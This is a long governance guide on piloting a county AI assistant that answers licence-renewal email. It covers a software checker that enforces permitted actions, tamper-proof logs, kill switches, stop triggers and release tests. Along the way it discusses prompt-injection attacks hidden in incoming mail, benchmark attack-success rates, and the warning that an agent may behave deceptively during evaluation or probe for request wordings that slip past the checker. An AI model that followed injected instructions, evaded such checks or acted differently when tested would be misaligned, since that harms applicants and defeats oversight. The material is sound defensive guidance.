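Oklahoma requires logs that can be added to but not changed, stored where the agent can't modify them. Where technically feasible, agencies should protect the logs with methods such as hash chaining, in which each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry. Editing an old entry breaks its match with the code in the next one. The joint guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

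The log must include the agent's name, the person behind each request, the task, the data and tools the agent used, any approvals or refusals, and the actions the agent attempted, including those it did not complete. If the county's checker refuses six requests in one morning to send mail to an unknown address, someone is probably attacking the assistant, but a log of only completed actions would not show those requests.

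Oklahoma requires logs that let an independent third party replay and evaluate each consequential action by an agent that handles benefits or payments or creates official records. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested one way to do this by writing the same policy twice, once in the program that controls the agent and once in a separate language, as a version an outside auditor can run on stored logs. The two versions gave the same result on all 720 generated test records. An auditor could therefore check whether an agency had applied its own policy, without having to trust the agency's software, though agreement between the versions doesn't mean the policy is good.

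The log can support replay even though the county decided to record only the type of each value. The auditor mostly needs the facts that the checker used, and few of these are personal. The log can record "recipient matches record: yes" and "routings in the past hour: 7". It can also keep the code computed from each approved reply. The reply stays in the case file, where the auditor can compute the code again to confirm that the county sent what the clerk approved.

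### What enforcement blocks and what it costs

Most of the recent tests use simulated office work with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. AgentDojo, the most common, covers banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. ASB is similar and includes ten kinds of agent.

| Study and test | Unsafe outcomes without enforcement | With enforcement | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | Little change |
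| Shi and colleagues, ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeeded | 3.9% | Little change |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo, strict policy | 14.1% of attacks succeeded | 0.6% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 33.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo, finer policy | 14.1% of attacks succeeded | 0.9% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 361 workplace and personal tasks | 106 tasks ended unsafely | 28 | Also intervened in 16% of tasks that were already safe |
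| Uppala, 200 tempting tasks | 4% to 37% with a written rule | 0% | On ordinary tasks, success rose 4 points for one model, fell 12 for another and barely changed for the third |

Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, works much like the county's checker. Each rule names a tool and the values that tool may receive, and Progent refuses any call that no rule permits. The main difference is that a language model writes the rules for each new task and revises them as the task proceeds. Ordinary software then checks whether a revision narrows or widens what the agent may do. Only widenings need approval, and they made up about 6% of revisions. In the main tests, the researchers approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded.

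The county doesn't need a model to write its rules, because its emails all fall under one purpose and its policy can stay fixed. It also shouldn't expect an attack success rate as low as 1.0%, because the separate evaluation of Progent found a higher rate.

Palumbo and colleagues enforced two policies with the same software. The strict policy refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The finer policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from. Both stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent finished almost twice as many tasks under the finer one.

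Every case in the county begins with an email from a stranger, so the strict policy would block every reply. The county instead holds replies for a clerk to approve, which takes clerks' time but still allows the work to be done.

Enforcement can also help an agent do its job. Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's and a shop's customer service rules into software and tried them on three leading models. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Nearly all the improvement came in tasks where FORGE had refused something, presumably because the refusal gave the agent a chance to correct a mistake. However, one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

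None of these figures is good enough to rank products. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that each enforcement system comes with its own benchmark, and that most tests involve attacks. An office will see far more ordinary mistakes than attacks, such as wrong advice about a document, and a checker can't catch most of those mistakes. The few attacks that still had an effect against FORGE worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE wasn't checking. The clerks therefore remain the main protection against a wrong reply.

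### Buying a product that can enforce the lists

Most county offices will buy an assistant instead of building one, and a supplier may call a line in the prompt a "guardrail". Oklahoma requires any platform that hosts a state AI agent to have seven capabilities. The requirements bind only Oklahoma's own agencies, but any office can copy them into a tender and ask suppliers to demonstrate each one.

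| Capability Oklahoma requires | A demonstration the county could ask for |
|---|---|
| Activity data that the state can see | Show every step of one case, including refused requests |
| Deterministic limits on actions, which give the same answer each time | Ask for a cancellation in 20 different wordings, and show 20 refusals by software |
| Policy checks on calls to outside systems | Change a reply's recipient to a stranger, and show the refusal |
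| A route to a person | Exceed the hourly routing limit, and find the held case in a clerk's queue |
| Automatic suspension | Trigger one of the agreed conditions |
| A standard form of agent identity | Find the assistant's own name in the case system's records |
| Logs and settings that the state can export | Open both in another company's software |

The refusals in the second row have to come from the checker. If the model itself declines 20 times, the supplier has shown only how the model behaved in those tests. The county can ask the supplier to replace the model with a simple script that requests the cancellation directly. If the checker enforces the limit, it will refuse that request too.

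Oklahoma also requires the contract to identify the companies that provide the model and other components, where data is stored, how to pause the agent or revoke its access, and the supplier's duties after an incident. The supplier must also provide a "system card" that describes the agent's abilities, limits, testing and known failures, and the card becomes part of the contract. The list of model providers may be the most useful item for the county, because a new model would restart the county's audit count.

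If a product can't enforce the three lists, the office can remove the assistant's permissions in the connected systems. This works whatever the assistant does, but it can't allow approved replies while blocking unapproved ones. The office can also put its own checker between the product and those systems, if the product makes its requests through a connection the office controls. Or it can withhold every tool that writes or sends, so that the assistant only drafts and a clerk copies the text into an email. The county would save less time than it hoped, but its clerks already read every reply.

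A product that works only through an employee's login, or that lets any user switch off approvals, is unsuitable even with a good prompt. Close monitoring doesn't make up for these flaws, because agents can act faster than people can review. A supervisor would see an alert about a misdirected letter only after it had been sent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that NCSC guidance from earlier in 2026 also raises the problem of agents outpacing human review.

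The county adds these rules to its boundary document.

- Every tool call passes through a checker that the county controls. The assistant has no other route to the case system or the mail server, and nothing runs if the checker fails.
- The assistant has its own account, without permission to change a licence's status. The checker holds the credentials.
- An approval covers one exact action, works once and expires after an hour.
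- The checker writes the log, including refused requests. Neither the assistant nor the clerks can edit it.
- Only the official who signed the boundary document may approve a change to the policy that gives the assistant more freedom. The supervisor may tighten the policy at any time.

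## Deciding in advance when the workflow must stop

If the renewal rules change and nobody updates the assistant, it can keep drafting wrong answers without breaking any limit that the county's software enforces. The office should write a stop boundary for such cases before launch. By the fourth week, somebody will have promised results to the county board, and anyone who proposes a limit will seem to be attacking the pilot.

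### Halting, suspending and ending

The agency needs separate rules for when to halt a single case, suspend the workflow and end the pilot. If officials can stop the workflow only by ending the pilot, they will hesitate to do so over a few incorrect letters.

| | Halt on one case | Suspend the workflow | End the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | Two licence records match the sender | An audit finds too many wrong drafts | The eight weeks are over, or the same fault causes a second suspension |
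| Who or what stops it | The assistant or the checking software | Software, or anyone working on the pilot | The official who signed the boundary document |
| Unfinished cases | A clerk takes over that case | Clerks take over every open case | Clerks keep the work for good |
| What a restart needs | Nothing, because other cases carry on | A known cause, a tested fix and a signature | A new proposal and a new approval |

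The fail-safe rule in the State of Oklahoma standard stops an agent that meets an undefined condition, a conflict between its limits, or a suspected integrity failure, such as a sign that someone has tampered with it. The standard doesn't specify whether the agent must stop for one case or for all of them. When the county's assistant finds two matching records, the problem concerns one applicant, so the assistant can go on to the next email. Tampering could affect every applicant, so it calls for suspending the assistant.

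A clerk who takes over a case needs to see what the assistant has already done, or she may route it twice. Once she has taken over, the assistant shouldn't return to the case, because if it could keep trying, it might eventually find a version of the request that the software allows.

For suspensions, Oklahoma requires agencies to be able to pause or deactivate an agent in at least these situations:

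- nobody clearly owns the agent
- it behaves outside its approved scope
- someone suspects a security event
- it opens data it has no authority to see
- it takes or attempts an unauthorised action
- continued operation poses an unacceptable risk.

This mostly requires an agency to be able to stop the workflow, and leaves the agency to decide whether to do so. Elsewhere, the standard requires an agency to suspend or deactivate an agent whose ownership becomes unclear, and to suspend any agent at level 3 or above that lacks continuous monitoring. By 28 October 2026, 90 days after the standard took effect, an agency also had to register each older agent at those levels, assign it to an accountable sponsor and put it under approved access controls, or else suspend it.

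The rule on ownership covers a common situation. If the licensing supervisor moves to another department, the assistant keeps drafting while its alerts go to an inbox nobody reads. The Government of Canada advises departments to pause or reassign a person's agents when that person leaves. A named delegate covers holidays, so an ordinary absence doesn't force a suspension.

When the county suspends the workflow, unopened emails stay in the shared inbox. The office should discard drafts waiting for approval, because a clerk in a hurry may send them, and cancel any approvals it hasn't yet used. Clerks then check the replies sent since the last clean audit for the error that caused the suspension.

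The guidance covers the end of a pilot in less detail. Digital NSW advises agencies to set exit criteria before a pilot begins, along with its purpose and measures of success, but doesn't suggest any criteria. The county needs at least a date and a level of failure at which it will stop the pilot. When the pilot ends, the administrator has to switch off the assistant and close its account. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to remove or repurpose an agent's tools, logs and data. Canada also advises agencies to archive the records they need. The county should export its logs before it closes the supplier's account.

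### A switch outside the agent

Canada's guide recommends a "kill switch" external to the agent and a plan for recovering from the agent's mistakes. The switch has to be external because the assistant may misread a message telling it to stop. The county's switch makes the checking software refuse every request and withdraws the assistant's credentials. It works even if the model supplier is offline.

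Under the Australian Government addendum, which is best-practice guidance, agencies "must" set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and map the switches to operational controls. Each agency chooses its own requirements, so the county could require a switch that takes effect within a minute, works from any clerk's screen and leaves the log running. Mapping the switches means writing down what each one turns off. If the assistant starts sending cases to the wrong desk, for example, the supervisor could turn off routing and leave drafting on.

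The workflow must sometimes stop without waiting for a person to act, because email arrives at night. Oklahoma requires platforms that host agents at level 3 or above to support automatic suspension on preset triggers. Each trigger needs a data source. The Digital Transformation Agency lists failed tool calls among the things agencies should monitor, which would matter in the county if the record lookup broke and the assistant began guessing expiry dates.

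Some stops need a person, and Oklahoma's standard defines an "intervention owner" who may pause an agent, disable it or reverse its actions. The role isn't among the three required for every agent, so an agency could document a way to pause a low-level agent without naming anyone to use it. The county names the supervisor and a deputy for this role, and also lets any clerk stop the assistant. The office loses an hour or two if a clerk does so by mistake. Only the official who signed the boundary document may restart the assistant, since the people running the pilot will usually want to carry on.

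### The manual fallback and drills

Stopping is practical only if somebody can do the work by hand. If a clerk takes six minutes to answer an email without the assistant, sixty emails a day take six hours, compared with two hours for checking drafts. If the office gives the other four hours to another project in the third week, it can no longer suspend the assistant without making applicants wait. It should keep those hours free for all eight weeks, even though the pilot will then save no staff time.

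Digital NSW suggests that before a pilot, agencies check that their shutdown paths work and write a continuity plan covering what might fail, how staff would find out and who would do what. Its checklist leaves the test of manual takeover and rollback until just before regular use. That is too late for the county, which uses the workflow to answer real applicants during the pilot.

A drill can test the switch and the fallback together. The supervisor plants a fault in a made-up applicant's case, without telling the clerks when, and times the response. Canada suggests measuring the time taken to pause the workflow, the time taken to fix the fault and the number of cases affected.

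Suppose the fault starts at 10:00 a.m. A clerk notices it at 10:20 and presses the button at 10:22, and the assistant stops within seconds. By 2:00 p.m., clerks are answering all email by hand and have corrected the affected cases. The time to pause is 22 minutes and the time to restore service is four hours. Noticing the fault took 20 of the 22 minutes, so a better alert might help much more than a faster switch. Because the assistant is limited to 20 routings an hour, it could have misrouted at most 20 cases in that time.

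### A weekly audit as a trigger

The stop rule for errors needs a numerical threshold, because some drafts will be wrong even when the assistant works as well as expected. Each week an officer from another licence desk, who approves none of the replies, checks 50 randomly chosen drafts against the rules and the record. The workflow is suspended if three or more are wrong. At five minutes a draft, the audit takes just over four hours a week.

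If each draft has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* wrong drafts among 50 is

C(50, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*),

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drafts from 50. At a true error rate of 2%, the audit finds no wrong drafts in 36.4% of weeks, one in 37.2% and two in 18.6%. Those add up to 92.2%, so the trigger fires in the other 7.8%. The chance of getting through eight weeks without a stop is 0.922 to the power of 8, or about 52%. An assistant that performs exactly as the office hoped therefore has a 48% chance of at least one needless suspension.

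| Wrong drafts that trigger a stop | Chance per week at 2% error | Chance of at least one stop in eight weeks at 2% | Chance per week at 5% | Chance per week at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 91% | 72% | 97% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 48% | 46% | 89% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 13% | 24% | 75% |

Raising the trigger to four would avoid most needless stops, but the audit would then miss an assistant with a 10% error rate in one week out of four. At 10%, about 30 of the week's 300 drafts are wrong. If clerks catch 70% of them, nine wrong replies go out, which cost $1,350 at the $150 each assumed earlier. A needless two-day suspension means writing 120 replies by hand at four extra minutes each, which adds eight hours of work and costs $360. On these figures, the office should accept some needless stops and keep the trigger at three.

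The $360 leaves out the effect on staff, who will start explaining away alarms after two false ones. A quick second check reduces that problem. When the trigger fires, the auditor checks 50 more drafts from the same week, and the office may restart if fewer than six of all 100 drafts are wrong. An assistant with a 2% error rate passes this check 86% of the time, and one with a 10% rate passes less than 3% of the time. The chance that a good assistant faces a long suspension during the pilot falls from 48% to about 8%. The office still has to correct whatever the auditor found, especially if all the errors have one cause, such as last year's fee.

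The audit is weakest at error rates in the middle of the range. At 5%, it triggers a stop in fewer than half of all weeks, though it has a 91% chance of doing so at least once in four weeks. Spreading the checks over the week can stop the workflow sooner. If the auditor checks ten drafts a day and the workflow stops at the third wrong one, an assistant with a 10% error rate will be stopped after 30 drafts on average, on Wednesday instead of Friday.

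### When one event is enough

A single disclosure of an applicant's details to a stranger suspends the workflow, as does any reply sent without approval or any change the assistant makes to a licence. The safeguards should have made these events impossible, so the office should not wait for a second case. The county's software sends a reply that uses a record only to the address on that record, after a clerk has read it. If the details still reach a stranger, the address was wrong, the software matched the wrong record or the clerk's check failed. Until the office knows which, the next reply may also reach the wrong person.

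A complaint of a disclosure may be mistaken, since applicants sometimes forget that they share an email address with a business partner. The office should still suspend the workflow before checking the complaint. Staff should be able to confirm from the log within about an hour whether a disclosure occurred.

The county treats blocked attempts differently from completed actions, although Oklahoma lists the two together. A blocked attempt halts only the affected case, and the supervisor decides whether several in one day justify further action. If a single attempt suspended the whole workflow, anyone could shut down the service by sending the county an email with hidden instructions.

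A single legal finding against the method should also be enough to stop the workflow. An audit wouldn't reveal the problem, because the auditor checks drafts against the office's own rules, and those rules may themselves be unlawful.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which followed fixed rules and wasn't AI, continued for years after such findings. It spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year, much as Michigan had spread quarterly wages, then asked people to disprove the resulting debts or pay them. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019.

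A Royal Commission reported on robodebt in July 2023. The warnings below come from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the legal magazine LSJ, and InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An internal analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Continued to develop the scheme |
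| November 2014 | Lawyers at the social services department advised that the averaging didn't accord with the law | Put the scheme to ministers in March 2015 without mentioning averaging |
| May and June 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond, far more than planners had assumed | Began the full scheme on 1 July |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal ruled the averaging unlawful | Neither appealed nor stopped |
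| March 2019 | A government solicitor told the department that a woman challenging her debt had a "very good" chance of winning | Dropped her debt and kept the scheme going for eight months |

The Commission found that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. The department suspended part of the scheme from February to August 2017, when it stopped applying averaged income to people who had received a first letter but hadn't completed a review. It also added a manual step before staff could calculate a debt by averaging. Neither change dealt with whether averaging was legal. Suspending a workflow achieves little if the office can restart it without resolving the problem that led to the suspension.

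If the agency had agreed to suspend every case after an adverse legal finding until an independent lawyer cleared the method, that rule would have applied in March 2017, 32 months before the scheme ended. A rule to stop when too many debts were inaccurate would have applied even earlier. Because 95% of debts differed from the manual figure, an auditor who checked 50 would have expected 47 or 48 mismatches, though some may have been small. The pilot could have prevented the launch if its exit criteria had included the response rate. A draft brief on the pilot's results existed by November 2015, but staff learned that it wouldn't go to the head of the department.

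Such rules might still have failed, because some of the people who would have applied them were hiding the problem. The Commission found that officials had withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) announced findings on 10 April that criticised the system's usability, planning and testing. The findings didn't settle whether the system was legal, and the departments later cited them to defend the scheme. The government was also counting on the savings, and according to the Attorney-General's Department summary, "it was never an option to stop".

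The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings. It also recommended that the departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they hadn't, and that the government consider a body that could audit automated decisions. Alerting senior officials helps only if they act on what they learn, and the Commission found that the department's head had done "nothing of substance" about evidence of illegality. The outside auditor is therefore the most useful of these ideas for a stop boundary. A county could approximate it by sending each week's audit result to its own auditor or to the county board.

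Stopping the scheme in 2017 also wouldn't have repaired the harm already done. By July that year, the responsible minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. The Commission found that he still didn't order a comprehensive review. Under a 2020 settlement, the government reimbursed about 430,000 debts worth more than A$720 million, according to LSJ.

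### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In September 2023 New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which used generative AI to answer business owners' questions but couldn't act in other systems. On 29 March 2024 reporters revealed that it was telling businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. Four days later Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot would stay online while staff fixed it, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added a warning not to use the answers as professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

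Earlier that month, the city's commissioner for small business services had told a panel that government could not risk losing the public's trust "even one time". This standard would have been a reasonable single-event trigger if the city had written it down as a rule and acted on it. Instead, the city extended the chatbot to general city services in March 2025.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When asked about business rubbish, it first replied that it had no information, then answered the same question in detail. In July and August 2025, 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer rated it negatively. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months, so the ratings can't show how often the chatbot was wrong. Officials said they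 had no plans to move it out of "beta" testing, so the pilot had no planned end.

The city claimed accuracy above 95%. The auditors objected that the city had divided by the questions it recorded rather than by all the questions people asked, and they calculated accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. If all the remaining answers count as errors, the county's trigger of three errors in 50 drafts would be reached in 72% to 99% of weeks at the auditors' rates. Even at 95% accuracy, it would be reached in 46% of weeks. An office should therefore define an error and the sample before launch. In the county, a draft that omits a missing document counts as wrong, and the auditor samples from every draft the assistant produced, including those a clerk later corrected.

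In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it was a way to save about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the coverage of its errors and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot offline by 4 February, 22 months after the first report.

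A fixed end date or a weekly audit could have stopped the chatbot much sooner. Business owners would have lost little, because the city's web pages already covered the same subjects. Neither measure would have made the answers accurate or reached an owner who had already kept employees' tips. A mayor who wanted the chatbot to stay online could also have ignored a stop trigger, unless someone else had the power to act on it.

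### The county's stop rules

The county adds these rules to its boundary document.

- The assistant halts on a case when its limits are unclear or the software blocks a forbidden action. A clerk finishes the case.
- One event suspends the workflow if it is a disclosure to the wrong person, an unapproved reply, a change to a licence record, a failure of the checking software or the log, a credible report of serious harm, a legal finding against the method, or a vacancy in the supervisor's or signing official's post with no named replacement.
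- Three wrong drafts in the weekly audit of 50 also suspend it. The auditor sends each result to the county's internal auditor as well as to the supervisor.
- Any clerk may stop the assistant. The signing official may restart it once staff have found the cause, tested a fix and contacted the applicants affected. After an audit stop, fewer than six of 100 drafts may be wrong. After a legal finding, a lawyer from outside the licensing office must clear the method.
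- The pilot ends after 40 working days, or earlier if the same fault causes a second suspension. Continuing needs a new decision.
- The office runs a drill before launch and another in the fourth week. It keeps enough clerk time free throughout to answer all 60 emails a day by hand.

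## Deciding whether the pilot may start

The county's boundary document is complete, but nobody has decided whether the assistant may work on real applicants' email. The office should make that a separate decision, with its own record, tests and signatures. It should also agree beforehand on what would make it refuse to start the pilot, because by the time it decides, staff will have spent months on the project and the start date may be on the county board's calendar.

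### What has to be in writing

The State of Oklahoma requires an agency to define 14 things in writing before it deploys any agent, even one that only searches and summarises:

- the business purpose and the expected value
- the agent's sponsor (the employee or official accountable for it), technical owner and, where applicable, data owner
- its autonomy level and its approved action space
- the systems, applications and data sources it may reach
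- the actions it may perform, and those that need human approval
- any sensitive or legally protected data involved
- whether staff can reverse each action
- logging requirements, the monitoring approach and the route for passing problems to a person
- the method for pausing, disabling or deactivating it
- the known risks, including those to the public.

If the agent reads material from outside the state government, as the county's assistant does, the approval documents must also identify the safeguards against prompt injection. The standard also covers pilots, so the safest reading is that a trial on real cases counts as deployment.

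The county's document already covers the 14 items on Oklahoma's list. It also includes several things the list lacks, including denied actions, an end date and a plan for doing the work by hand. The list's most important omission is when to pause the agent. An agency has to write down only how to pause it, so a sentence explaining which button to press would be enough.

### A checklist and a set of gates

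Digital NSW's optional checklist for pilots has 17 factors, including some that Oklahoma's list lacks, such as exit criteria, baseline measurements, cost alerts and a way to keep staff's knowledge of the work. A second checklist, for regular use, adds 13 more. Four of these would come too late for a pilot that answers real people, so the county does them before it starts: senior approval, live monitoring, an audit of which tools the agent can use, and training for the people who run it. Digital NSW leaves them until regular use to avoid needless delay during experiments, which makes sense when an agency is testing on invented cases.

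The World Economic Forum divides the work into three phases, and a team can't leave a phase until it passes a gate. At the design gate, the deployment owner and a separate risk owner approve the agent's purpose, context and authority. The team must also have planned a technical control for every limit on that authority and decided what evidence it will need for release. At the release gate, those controls must work in the live environment and be impossible to bypass in normal operation. The test results must meet the thresholds, monitoring must be running, and staff must have tested how to pause the agent, revoke its access and roll back its actions. The gate for live operation applies for as long as the agent runs, because reviews and incidents can reopen the approval. A team that fails a gate repeats the earlier steps.

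A team can often satisfy a checklist item by writing a plan, but to pass a gate it must prove that the plan works. The playbook's gates also take more work, and they are written for organisations with separate engineering, risk and compliance staff. A county office may have one administrator and a part-time lawyer. It can reasonably require proof for every control that restrains or stops the assistant, and accept a written plan for matters such as cost tracking.

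### Four tests before release

The county's action table lists 11 denied actions, from waiving a late fee to opening an attachment. In a test copy of the case system, a technician requests each one through the checking software, then requests an action that appears on no list. All 12 requests must fail, and the log must show all 12 refusals. No errors are acceptable, because the checking software is ordinary software and should give the same answer every time.

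The technician then tries the 11 actions directly, using the assistant's account. A cancellation must fail because the administrator has removed that permission. If any other action succeeds, only the checking software stops the assistant from taking it, so the office should withdraw the permission or record the weakness. The technician also tests the approvals by trying to send four replies: one that nobody approved, one that changed after approval, one whose approval is too old and one that has already been sent.

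**The county should test the assistant with hostile emails.** The Forum recommends tests that cover attacks, missing information, tool failures and cases that should go to a person. The county could write 100 hostile emails, including some with hidden instructions or forged addresses and a polite request from someone posing as an accountant. If the assistant resists all 100, its true failure rate on emails like these could still be about 3%, and real attackers can revise their messages. The pass mark should therefore depend on what the assistant is able to do. It should pass only if no forbidden action runs and nothing leaves the office without approval.

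The Forum also warns that an agent may behave deceptively during evaluation. The county can reduce this risk by basing its test emails on real ones and sending them from ordinary accounts. If the assistant makes far more mistakes in its first fortnight than in testing, the office should suspect that the tests were unrealistic.

The office should run the stop drill set out in its stop rules, but with the supervisor absent so that the deputy has to take charge. The drill also has to show that only the signing official can restart the assistant.

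In a shadow test lasting ten working days, the assistant receives a copy of each live renewal email, drafts a reply and proposes where to route the email. The software does not send the reply or route the email. Clerks answer the emails as usual without seeing the drafts. An auditor then checks a random sample of 300 of the 600 drafts.

The county passes the assistant if no more than nine of its 300 drafts are wrong. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% has a 92% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 5% has a chance of about 6%. The auditor should also check some of the clerks' replies to the same emails, without knowing whether a clerk or the assistant wrote each reply. An assistant that gets 3% wrong looks better when compared with clerks who get 4% wrong than when compared with perfection. Digital NSW likewise suggests comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

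Shadowing uses real personal data, so the supplier's contract, the data limits and the legal advice have to be in place before it begins. It can't test what happens when an applicant acts on a wrong answer or a clerk has to approve 60 drafts in a day. The Forum accepts that no test environment fully reproduces live conditions, which is one reason to keep a pilot small even after the workflow passes shadowing.

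### Who signs, and when to refuse

Oklahoma requires every agent to have a business owner, a technical owner and an executive owner. Agencies can't drop, delegate or replace these roles, even for a low-level agent that the executive owner doesn't have to approve. The agency keeps all its responsibility even when the state's chief information officer gives approval.

The standard allows a team to fill each role, but this is risky because a team can lose the one member who understood the agent without anyone noticing a vacancy. The county names three people: the licensing supervisor, the case-system administrator and the official who signs the boundary document.

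All three probably want the pilot to go ahead. Vought's memo M-25-21 addresses this problem for high-impact AI in US federal agencies by requiring someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system to review the impact assessment. The official who signs for the risk has to see the reviewer's comments. The county can ask its internal auditor to do this review. The auditor doesn't need a veto, but the signing official should have to answer each concern in writing.

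The signatures should apply to one exact version of the system, including the model, its instructions, the policy in the checking software and the permissions on its account. Otherwise the office might release a version it hasn't tested.

The county refuses to start if:

- a denied action succeeds, or the assistant can act without the checking software
- the shadow run produces more than nine wrong drafts in the sample of 300
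- one of the three owners is missing
- the lawyer hasn't confirmed that software may do this work
- the stop drill fails, or clerks don't have the time to take over by hand.

If an item fails its tests, it is safer for an official under pressure to approve a smaller pilot than to approve the full one and let staff fix the item later. If routing fails, for example, clerks can route the cases while the assistant only drafts. If the stop switch fails, the pilot has to wait, because every smaller version still needs it.

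### Changes that void the approval

Oklahoma requires a new review after a serious incident and before an agency changes the agent's autonomy, action space, integrations, data access, model, supplier, purpose, monitoring or human oversight. Under the federal memo, an update is a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading.

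Oklahoma's approach is easier to apply, since anyone can tell that a model has changed. The federal test is better for changes that nobody thought to list. For example, if the county halved the time clerks have for each reply, the assistant would not change, but the evidence about the review would no longer be reliable.

Model upgrades will probably cause the most difficulty. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team built the UK government's question-answering service so that upgrades are part of normal operation. This lets a service improve quickly, but Oklahoma's rule would require a review of each new model first. An eight-week pilot can keep one model throughout, provided the supplier agrees. The checking software should refuse requests from any other version.

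| Change in the county | What happens before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| A new model or supplier | The approval ends. The office repeats all four tests and signs again. |
| A new tool, data field or kind of recipient | The office sorts the new action, tests it and signs again. |
| Another licence type or a new purpose | The office writes a new boundary document. |
| Less time or fewer trained clerks for review | The signing official approves a lower daily cap or suspends the workflow. |
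| An update to the case system | The administrator repeats the tests for side effects and denied actions. |
| A new fee or a correction to the instructions | The supervisor checks the assistant's answers to 50 saved emails. The approval stands if they are right. |
| A tighter limit or an extra approval | The supervisor makes the change at once and records it. |

### How far a stop boundary is a precondition

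Few governments require an agency to set stop conditions before a pilot. Oklahoma mostly leaves them to the agency, and Canada and New South Wales only recommend arrangements for stopping or ending a pilot.

US federal rules can ask less of a pilot than of regular use. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its seven minimum practices for high-impact AI on four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
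- the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- where possible, people who may interact with the AI get enough notice to choose whether to take part
- the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption sets no numerical limits on scale or duration and names no stop conditions. One of the minimum practices calls for a fail-safe "when practicable", and the exemption further weakens that requirement for pilots. The memo also requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs poorly. Because the exemption covers only the minimum practices, a careful official would assume that a pilot still needs this plan.

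The exemption appears to remain in force. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later White House budget office memo, deals with contracts for language models. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel agency was still separating uses of AI in hiring that need extra risk management from those that don't. Neither document proves that the exemption is unchanged, so a federal agency should check with its chief AI officer.

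The condition on choice is worth copying even where the memo doesn't apply. The county's renewal notices can include a second email address that only clerks read. Applicants who prefer a person can write there before the assistant has seen anything about them. An opt-out line in the assistant's reply would come too late, because the assistant would already have read their message.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 60 lets a provider test some high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market if the national authority has approved the test plan. A test normally lasts no more than six months, participants generally have to give informed consent, and staff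 must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. After a serious incident, the provider must deal with the problem immediately or else suspend or end the test. The provider must also have a procedure for recalling the system when a test ends this way.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which include Article 14, until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. An agency in the EU should ask its lawyer which date is now in force. An assistant like the county's might fall outside the high-risk class, since it drafts letters and does not make decisions.

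### The case for requiring one anyway

An office is freest to set a stop rule before anyone depends on the pilot's success. Robodebt and MyCity both continued long after clear warnings. Officials can become committed to a project even before there is anything to test. In August 2025, the UK government was already suggesting that Britain could be the first country to use AI agents at scale, though it had not yet chosen a company to help build its agent.

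Speed is another reason. An assistant that handled one email every ten seconds would finish the county's 2,400 in under seven hours, so a project board that met weekly might learn of a fault only after the assistant had answered everyone. The county's hourly and daily limits prevent that, but an office that lets an agent act alone may have nothing to slow the agent down.

Pilots may also have fewer protections than regular services, as the federal exemption shows. The usual justification, that a pilot is small and short, holds only if a rule keeps it small and ends it on time.

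Success criteria chosen after a pilot are easy to fit to the results. Suppose the assistant makes no difference, and the county measures ten things, from reply times to satisfaction scores. If each has an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Someone can then claim that the pilot was meant to improve that measure.

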